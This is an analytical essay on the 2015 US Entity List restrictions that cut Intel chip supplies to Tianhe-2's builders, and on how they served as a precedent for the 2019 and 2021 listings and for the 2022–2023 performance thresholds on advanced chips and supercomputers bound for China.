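# The 2015 Tianhe-2 export restrictions as a precedent for later US controls on computing exports to China

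## The 2015 decision: four Chinese supercomputing institutions lose access to Intel chips

On February 18, 2015, the United States put four Chinese institutions on a list of foreign organizations that American companies may not supply without a license. They were the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, and the National Supercomputing Centers in Guangzhou, Changsha and Tianjin. NUDT had used some 80,000 Intel chips to build Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and an upgrade due that year was to add more. The listing, together with a license refusal a few months earlier, ended the supply of Intel chips.

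US officials have since restricted computing exports to China far more broadly, and have cited this case in doing so. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), which put more Chinese supercomputer developers on the same list, the Bureau of Industry and Security recalled that it had listed NUDT in 2015 for using American processors in machines with a suspected nuclear use. The case is a precedent if that means only that later officials cited it. Whether it influenced their decisions is much harder to show, because officials who cite an old case may have had separate reasons to act.

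### Who controls exports, and how

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export rules for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. These rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether goods "subject to the EAR" need a license depends on the kind of control BIS has chosen.

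An item-based control depends on what the goods are. BIS usually sets a performance threshold, and any computer or chip above it needs a license for the countries concerned, whoever the buyer is. An end-use control depends on what the goods are for, so even an ordinary computer needs a license if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to design nuclear weapons. An end-user control depends on who receives the goods. Sellers can apply an item-based control by checking a data sheet, and an end-user control by checking a list of names. An end-use control is harder to apply because sellers have to know what the customer will do with the goods, and the customer may have reason to hide it.

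The Entity List is an end-user control. It began as a public warning about organizations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the notice that contains the Tianhe-2 decision. The grounds for listing later widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

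The End-User Review Committee, not BIS alone, decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add an organization, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a listing in place. The committee also sets a license review policy for each organization, such as a "presumption of denial", which makes refusal the default, or "case-by-case" review, which leaves the outcome open.

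### Tianhe-2 and its planned upgrade

Tianhe-2, or "Milky Way-2", was housed at the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou. NUDT designed it, and the Chinese server company Inspur helped build it. In a June 2013 press release, *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org*, Intel called it the largest all-Intel system ever built. Each of its 16,000 nodes held two Intel Xeon server processors and three Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors, which take over heavy numerical work.

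Most of the rest of Tianhe-2 was Chinese. Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, said in Welitzkin's *Blocking of chip exports could backfire* (2015) that apart from the Intel chips the machine's technology "was developed domestically". That included the network connecting the nodes and a processor called the FT-1500, which ran the service part of the system. The FT-1500 had a peak speed of 144 billion calculations per second. One model of Xeon Phi from the generation in Tianhe-2 managed about 1,200 billion, according to *International HPC Activities*, a 2016 slide deck by Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps to compile the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. China could therefore build nearly everything in the machine except the Intel chips, which did most of the calculating.

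Tianhe-2 reached 33.86 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) on Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a very large system of linear equations. Its theoretical peak, the combined maximum speed of all its chips, was about 55 petaflops, according to Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015).

The plan was to double the machine's peak performance. Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades* makes it look like a tripling because it compares the planned peak of more than 110 petaflops with the existing 33, which was not a peak figure. The upgrade depended on Intel chips, but reports differ on which ones. Silicon UK wrote of new Xeon chips, while TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015) reported that the operators would buy the same models again.

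Intel's press release described Tianhe-2 as an open platform for research and education, funded by a national technology program, Guangdong province and the city of Guangzhou. It mentioned uses in weather prediction, energy and medicine. TOP500's *Tianhe-2 (MilkyWay-2)* reports that NUDT itself also listed "government security applications", which Intel left out. That phrase is broad and could cover many uses short of nuclear weapons.

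### From a notice to Intel to a public listing

Intel lost the business before any of the four institutions appeared on the list. It told US authorities about its part in the upgrade in 2014, according to Silicon UK. That August, the Commerce Department replied that Intel needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts to Inspur "for use in specific previously disclosed supercomputer projects", according to an Intel statement quoted in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*. Intel stopped the shipments and applied for a license. China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the government denied the application late that fall.

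Intel did not name the legal basis for the August notice. The notice resembles the use of a power that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had described about ten years earlier in its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. Under that guidance, an exporter needs a license for a high-performance computer, even one that would otherwise need none, if BIS individually informs it that the machine will serve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. If BIS used this power, the government began with an end-use control on one company's sales for particular projects, which the February listing then turned into an end-user control that bound every exporter.

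The February listing drew little attention for seven weeks, until the website VR World reported it in April. Xinhua's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015) followed on April 10 with Intel's version of events. The late publicity has confused the dates in some accounts. *High performance computing* (2015), an article on US-Chinese rivalry in the field, states that the Commerce Department stopped Intel's exports in April on the basis of the February listing. Intel, which was in a position to know, dates the halt to August 2014 and places the refusal before the listing.

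### What the rule contains

BIS justified the decision by saying that NUDT had used American "multicores, boards, and (co)processors" to produce Tianhe-2 and the older Tianhe-1A, and that both computers "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

Nobody disputed the hardware, which Intel had advertised, so the case rests on the belief about how it was used. BIS published no evidence for that belief. In its notice, BIS did not describe the suspected calculations or say where they took place, although the centers did not all have the same equipment. Slides by the National University of Defense Technology (2015) show Tianhe-1A systems in Tianjin and Changsha and Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou. The legal test requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organization is involved in harmful activities or poses a significant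 risk of becoming involved, but it does not require the committee to publish those facts.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Restricting Supercomputer Chip Exports To China* called this reason for the restrictions strange, since China already had nuclear weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, suggests a fairly good answer. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few countries have. For those that do, a powerful computer can reduce or replace further tests and help to conceal progress on new weapons. A state that already has the bomb can therefore gain more from a supercomputer than a state that has never tested one. This makes the American worry about China understandable, but it isn't evidence of what the supercomputer in Guangzhou was used for.

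Exporters needed a license for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, whenever one of the four institutions was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. BIS allowed none of the exceptions that exporters can often use. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* pointed out that BIS did not list Inspur. Inspur could therefore go on buying Xeon chips for other customers, but exporters still needed a license to send it chips for Tianhe-2. BIS also skipped the usual public comment period, arguing that advance warning would give the organizations time to stock up or set up aliases.

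The rule's license review policy for the four Chinese institutions was milder than most reports suggested. It called for case-by-case review, while seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates added in the same notice faced a presumption of denial. The committee tied those seven to the Haqqani Network, a militant group that the US government classes as terrorist. On paper, exports to the Chinese institutions therefore had a better chance of being licensed, even though one of the four was a military university suspected of nuclear weapons work. BIS did not explain the difference.

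The press largely missed this distinction. Xinhua wrote of a "Denial List" and repeated a line from the Wall Street Journal that such licenses are "usually subject to a policy of denial". That phrase appears in the notice only in a general description of the Entity List. The lawyer Christopher Brewster explained the distinction to Welitzkin and expected rigorous review, with some refusals. It is doubtful that the milder wording made much difference in practice, since the government had refused the one application that Intel described even before the listing existed.

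### Objections and the Chinese response

Intel complied but disagreed. "We don't believe the license was necessary," its spokesman Chuck Mulloy told Xinhua, adding that the chips were off-the-shelf products sold around the world. Dongarra suspected a broader aim of stopping high-performance computing from spreading in China. Xinhua presented the move as an apparent attempt to hold back a competitor, and pointed out that the US Department of Energy had just announced funding for a new supercomputer. The timing is weak evidence of that motive, since the listing was already seven weeks old. Simon thought the Commerce Department must have had serious security concerns to give up the sales. With no published evidence, outsiders could only guess at the motive.

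Both scientists also expected the decision to speed up China's work on its own processors. The operators eventually replaced the Xeon Phi chips with a Chinese accelerator, as HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator, boast 94 petaflops peak* (2017) reported.

The first Chinese reactions were muted. An employee of the Guangzhou center told CIO that "we are not very clear on this situation", and Tianhe-2's designers said that the machine served scientific work such as genome research. Then, at the end of July 2015, Beijing announced export controls on advanced drones and on computers faster than 8 teraflops (8 trillion calculations per second). Gao (2015), in *Super computer exports restricted*, called this a ban. *High performance computing* describes a license requirement and presents it as China's response to the American listing. The timing fits, but in Xinhua's *China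 restricts drone, supercomputer exports to protect national security* (2015), a commerce ministry spokesman cited national security, the healthy development of the industry and China's international obligations. If the controls were retaliation, they differed from the American ones in that China set a performance threshold, at less than a four-thousandth of Tianhe-2's Linpack speed, instead of naming institutions.

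### Earlier controls on computers

Earlier American controls also used thresholds. The United States had restricted computer exports for decades, and in 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other major supercomputer maker, to coordinate sales to third countries. By the 1990s it measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers in 1996 and put China in the third. Military and weapons users there needed a license for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and all other users needed one above 7,000. Ordinary computers soon exceeded these limits. By 2004 a new desktop reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and the government had already raised the licensing threshold for China to 190,000. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, recalled in April 2015 that he had come to oppose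 tight limits because they were hurting the American computer industry.

Concern about particular users was not new either. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license to a military weapons research institute in Changsha, and the machine was returned to the United States that November. Russia reportedly evaded US license requirements to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. Those disputes concerned finished computers, but by 2013 NUDT was assembling its own from tens of thousands of ordinary commercial server chips. A threshold low enough to cover such chips would have restricted a large part of Intel's trade with China. In the Tianhe-2 case, an early attempt to deny processors to supercomputer builders, BIS avoided this by listing the buyers.

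### The limits of the decision

In 2015, BIS restricted exports by buyer and set no performance threshold. Even a slow chip needed a license if it was going to the Guangzhou center, while the listing did not restrict sales of the fastest Xeon to Chinese internet companies. NUDT's slides show more national centers in Wuxi, Shenzhen and Jinan, with machines from other Chinese developers, but BIS did not list those centers.

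Chips from other countries also remained available. The license requirement covered American products and exports from the United States, and BIS did not add a special foreign direct product rule, which would have extended US law to chips made abroad with American technology. Simon suggested China could turn to designs from the British company ARM. The Register asked how the decision might affect Chinese firms already developing processors on IBM's Power architecture, which IBM had opened to them.

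BIS objected only to nuclear use of the computers and did not mention artificial intelligence in its reasons for the listing.

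## The listings of 2019 and 2021: from computing centers to chip designers

Three of the four organizations listed in 2015 were computing centers that ran on Intel chips. The five that BIS added on June 24, 2019 developed computers and processors or owned companies that did. Sugon, a computer maker in Beijing, had built 10 of China's 20 fastest supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. The others were the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, Higon, and two Chengdu Haiguang companies in which Higon held shares. One of these, known as Hygon, designed server processors.

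### New grounds: exascale computers and military ties

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed five more organizations in 2019, it named Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and NUDT as the three organizations leading China's development of exascale computers. These computers perform at least a quintillion calculations per second (one exaflop), about 30 times Tianhe-2's benchmark speed. BIS had cited suspected nuclear work in 2015, but it made no such claim about the five new organizations.

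BIS also cited military ties. It wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users of its computers, and that a research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) owned the Jiangnan Institute. The first claim was easy to check. Around 2016, Sugon's website called contributing to China's national defense its fundamental mission, according to the hardware news site HEXUS. BIS therefore had better public evidence than in 2015, but its charge was much broader, because a military customer can use a computer for almost anything.

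Exascale development is harder to interpret as a ground for listing. O'Keeffe (2019), in *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions*, pointed out that supercomputers help in developing nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defense, and that the two countries were competing for dominance in the field. BIS did not say which of these concerns led it to cite exascale development. Critics in 2015 could only guess that Washington wanted to slow a competitor, but after 2019 they could at least point to a rule in which BIS gave leadership in a technology as one of its reasons.

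Sugon owned most of Higon, and Higon owned part or most of each of the two Chengdu companies. Because of these ties, BIS concluded that all three posed a "significant risk" of becoming involved in harmful activities, though it did not accuse them of any. It set a presumption of denial for all five organizations.

The Jiangnan Institute is easy to confuse with the National Supercomputing Center in the same city. The center, which BIS did not list until 2021, houses Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest computer until 2018.

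### NUDT's second name

The 2019 rule also changed NUDT's entry. BIS reported that since 2015 the university had bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. The connection was not hard to spot, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defense technology" and all four addresses are in the same district of Changsha as the one BIS had listed. But an exporter who only checked the English name and address against the list would have found no match. BIS did not disclose what NUDT bought or who sold it, so the value of the evasion is unknown.

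BIS added the alias and the addresses, and it moved NUDT, which had built Tianhe-2, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Its explanation of the rule mentions only the alias and the addresses, and the stricter policy appears only in the table of entries at the end. The Guangzhou center, which housed Tianhe-2, stayed under the milder case-by-case policy for at least another year. A copy of the Entity List in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*, which includes changes from June 2020, still shows that policy for the center.

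In its 2015 decision, BIS mentioned only nuclear explosive activities. When it recalled that decision in this rule, it wrote of computers believed to support nuclear explosive simulation "and military simulation activities", an addition that brought the 2015 case closer to the new grounds.

### AMD's venture with Hygon

Hygon mattered because its processors came from an American design. They used x86, the set of basic instructions that Intel and AMD processors run and most server software uses. With a license to x86 designs, a Chinese company could produce its own chips to run existing software instead of buying chips from Intel or AMD.

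AMD had provided that license through a joint venture it formed in February 2016 with Higon, also known as THATIC, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2019), a quarterly report to investors. AMD held a majority of one of the venture's two companies and a minority of the other. It contributed patents in exchange for its shares, and Higon supplied the money. AMD licensed chip designs to the venture for $293 million, payable as the venture reached agreed milestones, plus royalties on sales. A second agreement in March 2017 covered development work and provided for more royalties.

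AMD confirmed that the 2019 listing covered the venture itself. BIS described Higon as the majority owner of Hygon, so AMD's majority stake must have been in the other Chengdu company. The US government had apparently put a company mostly owned by an American chipmaker on its export blacklist.

Days after the listing, the Wall Street Journal accused AMD of having given China the "keys to the kingdom". Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* summarizes the charges and prints the company's reply. The newspaper reported that Pentagon officials had wanted AMD to submit the deal to the committee that reviews foreign investments, and that AMD had refused, believing the committee had no authority over joint ventures. AMD answered that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments from 2015 onward, that no agency had objected, and that Commerce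 had told it the technology was not restricted. Both accounts could be true, since officials can ask for a review without formally objecting to a deal. Fortune (2019) reported that the newspaper stood by its story. TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) disputed how much China had gained, arguing that such deals were common and that this one did little to reduce Chinese dependence on American chips.

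If Commerce did tell AMD that the technology was unrestricted, BIS restricted the chip designs in 2019 the same way it had restricted Intel's Xeon chips in 2015, by listing the recipients. Listing could cover designs because "items subject to the EAR" include software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The 2015 listing had covered these too, but the supercomputing centers had mainly needed finished chips from America.

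AMD said that it had restricted trade with the listed companies and taken steps to prevent further technology transfers. The effect was smaller than the headlines suggested. Shortly before the listing, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had told Tom's Hardware that the company was not licensing any newer designs to the venture. That left the venture with Zen, the design behind AMD's 2017 server chips. AMD had also already earned most of its money from the venture. Tom's Hardware put AMD's licensing revenue from it at $286 million up to March 2019, though this may include some income from the second agreement.

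The listing did not dissolve the venture or take back the designs either. AMD still described the venture as its own in its annual report for 2019. The data site OpenCapital shows AMD earning $12 million from licensed intellectual property in 2021 and $102 million in 2022. The site does not name the payer, but AMD put the venture's fees and royalties in the same category in its 2019 accounts, so at least some of this income probably came from sales of Hygon chips.

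### The April 2021 rule

On April 8, 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added seven more organizations to the Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2021). Four were National Supercomputing Centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three designed chips: Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for exports to all seven.

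BIS wrote that the seven organizations had acquired American goods for activities that supported Chinese military users, China's "destabilizing military modernization efforts, and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction. It did not specify which organization had done which. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was more concrete in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), naming nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples of what supercomputers help to develop. Neither text mentions the 2015 listing. According to Grevatt (2021), the 2021 listing was the Biden administration's first move of this kind against China's military modernization. With it, three administrations in a row had used the Entity List against Chinese supercomputing.

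BIS did not explain why it included chip designers, but the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer in Wuxi suggests a reason. It runs on more than 40,000 Chinese processors, so a ban on selling Intel chips to its operators would have made little difference to it. The designers of Chinese processors, however, still depended on American design software. *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, named the American companies Cadence and Synopsys as Phytium's suppliers. A consultant in Shanghai told the newspaper that every chip design company he had met in ten years in China used software from at least one of the two.

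The rule may have come too late to affect the first Chinese exascale machines. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* cites an unnamed source who said that two of them, both built on Chinese chip designs, had passed the exascale mark in benchmark runs in March 2021.

### Phytium and hypersonic weapons

Phytium presented itself as a commercial company that hoped to rival Intel. Business records that Nakashima and Shih consulted show that a state electronics group, the city of Tianjin and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin founded it in August 2014. NUDT ran that center, and BIS listed both in February 2015 but did not list Phytium for another six years. At the time, a listing did not automatically extend to a company's affiliates, so BIS had to name Higon and the Chengdu companies individually in 2019.

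The investigation linked Phytium's chips to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Sichuan, which a PLA major general directs. The center has been on the Entity List since 1999 for contributing to the spread of missiles. It unveiled a supercomputer in 2016, and in papers from 2018 and 2019 its scientists reported running their calculations on Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips.

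This showed that a military research center used the chips, but not what it used them for, because the papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The investigation relied on former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous, to link the chips to those weapons. Their inference is plausible, because designers of a hypersonic missile have to compare hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. Iain Boyd of the University of Colorado estimated that the work could take a decade without supercomputers. The public case against Phytium was still more detailed than anything BIS had published about Tianhe-2, although it came from journalists and BIS did not refer to it in the rule.

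The Chinese foreign ministry called the listings an abuse of power to preserve an American "technological monopoly and hegemony".

### What Phytium's Taiwanese suppliers did

Phytium designed its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them. Another Taiwanese company, Alchip, completed the designs and dealt with TSMC on Phytium's behalf. Before the listing, both Taiwanese companies denied knowing of any military use of the chips, and Alchip said that Phytium had signed an agreement ruling out such use. Yet in a 2018 press release, Alchip mentioned working with "China's National Supercomputing Center", three years after BIS listed the first centers of that name.

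Alchip stopped all production for Phytium within days, although Phytium had supplied about 39 percent of Alchip's revenue in 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Alchip's shares lost 28 percent of their value in four trading sessions. TSMC said only that it would obey the law. *US-China tech war* (Feng and Pan, 2021) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Phytium but would complete earlier ones. Phytium would then have to rely on its stock of advanced chips, which Chinese factories could not yet make in bulk.

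It was unclear whether American law required any of this. Alchip was still collecting documents so that its US lawyers could determine whether the chips were "subject to EAR", according to the Global Times (2021), a Chinese state newspaper. TSMC's reported decision to finish old orders also casts doubt on whether they were. BIS had exempted only goods already in transit on April 8, so TSMC would have needed a license to deliver the rest if the chips had been subject to the EAR.

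### Chips made abroad

The three rules differ in their targets, grounds and review policies:

| Rule | Organizations added | Stated grounds | License review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; NSCCs in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | American chips in computers believed to serve nuclear explosive activities | Case-by-case |
| June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; two Chengdu Haiguang companies; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute | Exascale development, military ties, or ownership links to Sugon | Presumption of denial, extended to NUDT |
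| April 2021 | NSCCs in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai design center | Acquiring American goods to support the military, its modernization or WMD programs | Presumption of denial |

All three applied only to items subject to the EAR. Goods made outside the United States are often not subject to it, even when the factory uses American equipment. This mattered little in 2015, when NUDT was buying chips from an American company. It was a serious gap for a designer such as Phytium, because BIS could cut off Phytium's design software but not necessarily the chips TSMC made for it in Taiwan.

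Washington had already encountered this problem with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. According to the Reuters report *US China hawks seek to cut sales of chipmaking tools to Beijing*, BIS's 2019 listing of Huawei restricted the company's American suppliers but not sales of commercially available chips made abroad. In 2020 BIS therefore expanded the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made for Huawei with American equipment. It marks companies subject to this rule with a "footnote 1" on the Entity List.

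Two Republican lawmakers, Michael McCaul and Tom Cotton, asked for the same footnote for Phytium. In a letter reproduced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*, they supported the listing but argued that BIS had to add a foreign direct product rule. BIS had attached no footnote to any of the seven entries. Alchip and TSMC had stopped new business anyway, so at first the gap mattered more legally than in practice, but enforcement depended on foreign companies being cautious. "It's not TSMC's job to be a policeman for the United States," the analyst Mark Li told Nakashima and Shih. Later that year, reports of a possible new Chinese hypersonic test revived the argument in Washington over Chinese companies' access to TSMC, according to The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles*.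 BIS did not write a foreign direct product rule for listed supercomputing organizations until October 2022.

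## The rules of October 2022 and 2023: from named institutions to performance thresholds

For seven years after the Tianhe-2 decision, a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could generally buy the fastest American server chips without a license. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released a rule that required a license to export any chip above a set speed to China, whoever the buyer was. Many slower parts also needed a license if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer.

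BIS cited the Tianhe-2 case in explaining the rule. It wrote that it had already listed 28 Chinese organizations that raised the same concerns, and gave as examples the four listed in February 2015, the five in 2019 and the seven in 2021. It used these cases to support its claim that Chinese supercomputers help to develop weapons. It did not discuss whether the 2015 listing had worked, and it added no evidence about what Tianhe-2 had calculated.

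### What changed for the 28 organizations

Sixteen of the 28 came from the three supercomputing rules. The other 12 were three universities, three chip developers, and six surveillance and artificial intelligence companies, including SenseTime and Megvii. BIS wrote that it had listed all of them between 2015 and 2021, but its table shows that one university had been on the list since 2001 and one chip institute only since August 2022.

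The license review policy in the Guangzhou center's entry changed from case-by-case to a presumption of denial. The entry also gained a "footnote 4", which extended the license requirement to many goods made abroad. It cites only the rules of 2015 and 2022, so case-by-case review apparently applied from 2015 until 2022. BIS explained the footnote at length but listed the stricter review policy only in the table, as it had for NUDT in 2019. The entries for the centers in Changsha and Tianjin changed in the same way.

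The grounds for the controls now included artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that China was using advanced computing for military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance of its citizens, as well as for designing nuclear weapons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its clearest reason for going beyond named institutions a year later, in replies to public comments. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian and military organizations to share technology. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), this made it much harder for officials and exporters to tell which sales were purely civilian. If that is right, a list of military buyers will always be incomplete. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made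 in China. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips.

### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

As with Intel in 2014, the government first wrote to individual companies. In August 2022 it sent letters to Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it needed a license to sell its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. AMD reported a similar requirement for its MI250.

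Both letters took effect at once, and a public rule followed each, about six months later for Intel and six weeks later for Nvidia. But the letter to Intel concerned particular projects that the company had disclosed, while the letter to Nvidia covered exports to two countries and extended to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 both in speed and in how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The letter to Nvidia therefore already used a performance threshold, and the October rule applied one to every exporter.

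### The chip threshold

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered categories, and it created a new one, 3A090, for advanced chips. In 2022, this category covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory, and that scored at least 4,800 for processing speed. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

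The A100 was just above the threshold. Nvidia's data sheet lists a data link of 600 gigabytes per second and 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992.

The item-based control closed the most obvious gap in the earlier listings, which did not cover buyers BIS had not named. A buyer can no longer avoid the restrictions by using a second name, as NUDT did, because sales to any buyer in China need a license. A related category, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips, so sellers cannot avoid the control by shipping the chips inside a server. BIS set a presumption of denial for most license applications.

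In the 1990s the government kept raising its thresholds as ordinary computers overtook them, but this time it wanted the gap to widen. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, rejected the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of China and called for "as large a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security later described the October controls as consistent with that policy, but said it might have to revise the thresholds over time.

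### The supercomputer control

A builder can also make a very fast machine out of slower chips, as NUDT did with Tianhe-2. BIS therefore added an end-use control, section 744.23 of the EAR. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of racks filling a 6,400-square-foot room. An exporter who knows that a chip or computer part will go into such a machine in China needs a license, even if the part is far below the 4,800 threshold. No license exceptions apply, and BIS presumes denial.

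Unlike the earlier listings, this control covers a machine at an unlisted center and the parts that an unlisted company buys for it. BIS can also inform a company individually that a particular sale needs a license, much as it apparently did with Intel in 2014.

Like any end-use control, section 744.23 depends on what exporters know. One commenter pointed out that an operator could quietly upgrade a smaller computer past 100 petaflops after a sale, and asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers. BIS replied that it would keep adding such organizations to the Entity List, which therefore remained necessary alongside the new control. BIS expected section 744.23 to produce only five more license applications a year for supercomputers, compared with 1,600 for the new chip and computer categories.

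### Chips made abroad

Phytium's ability to have its chips made in Taiwan had shown the limits of a listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the problem in 2022, writing that conventional controls would not be enough because many supercomputer parts based on American technology "are not produced in the United States".

Its answer was three foreign direct product rules, all of which start by asking how a product was made. A foreign product can fall under them if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Since most advanced chip factories use American equipment, a great many chips meet this condition. Each rule then adds its own condition:

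- The advanced computing rule applies if the product is above the chip threshold and is going to China.
- The supercomputer rule applies if the product is for a Chinese supercomputer, whatever its own speed.
- The footnote 4 rule applies if one of the 28 organizations takes part in the transaction, or if the product will go into something that one of them makes, buys or orders.

The footnote 4 rule closed the gap that the lawmakers McCaul and Cotton had complained about in 2021. TSMC needs an American license to make a chip that Phytium has ordered, even if the chip is slow.

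BIS also restricted Chinese chip designers that it had not listed. A company based in China that uses American software to design a chip above the threshold needs a license to send the production data to a foreign factory. BIS justified the requirement by citing the "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips reaching the Chinese military. It did not name the chips, but Phytium's are the best-known candidates.

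The rule also restricted the equipment China would need to make advanced chips. The 2015 decision had left China free to replace Intel's chips with its own, but BIS now treated Chinese production of advanced chips as a threat in itself.

### Would the 2022 thresholds have covered Tianhe-2? (author's calculation)

Tianhe-2's Xeon Phi chips would have fallen far below the chip threshold of 4,800. A Xeon Phi of that generation performed about 1.2 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, so its score is 1.2 × 64, or about 77, roughly one sixtieth of the threshold.

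Tianhe-2 as built would also have fallen below the thresholds that define a supercomputer in section 744.23. Its theoretical peak was about 55 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, a little over half the threshold. On 32-bit numbers, which its Intel chips processed twice as fast, the peak was about 110 petaflops, against a threshold of 200.

The planned upgrade, at more than 110 petaflops, would have met the threshold if it was compact enough. Tianhe-2 and its surroundings took up about 7,750 square feet, more than the 6,400 in BIS's example, but that included storage cabinets and other equipment. The computing cabinets alone would probably have fit within the limit. If so, Intel would have needed a license to supply even ordinary Xeon chips for the upgrade, although Inspur was not on the Entity List. Intel could hardly have claimed not to know about the project, since it had told the government about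 it.

On these numbers, the supercomputer control could have led to the same refusal as in 2014 without anyone naming an institution. It would not have affected the existing machine, which BIS believed was in use for nuclear work, so BIS would still have needed the Entity List for that. The comparison is a little unfair because BIS wrote the 2022 rule for computers almost a decade newer.

The chip threshold is aimed at AI instead. Simulations of physical processes, including nuclear explosions, typically need 64-bit numbers, while AI models can be trained with much shorter ones. At 64 bits the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations per second, for a score of 1,248, about a quarter of the threshold. The rule therefore covers the chip because of its speed on the shorter numbers used in AI. The data-transfer test also suggests a focus on AI, because training a large model means spreading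 the work over many chips that constantly exchange results.

The two controls overlap. About 5,100 A100s together reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, so a large AI data center can count as a supercomputer even if it runs no simulations.

### The October 2023 revision

Nvidia soon had a version of the A100 for China, the A800, with its data link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but needed no license, because the 2022 rule covered only chips that met both thresholds.

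In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer test, so a speed score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. BIS wrote in one reply to commenters that it was keeping the test, but the revised category does not contain it. It also renamed the score "total processing performance" and defined the calculation more precisely, because companies had complained that there was no agreed definition of an operation.

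BIS also introduced "performance density", the total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 is covered if its density is at least 5.92. Without this test, a manufacturer could have avoided the controls by dividing a fast chip into smaller ones and selling more of them. Half an A100, for example, would score only 2,496 but have the same density as the whole chip.

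| | A100 | A800 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score (312 × 16) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 in both rules |
| Data link, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 600 in 2022; dropped in 2023 |
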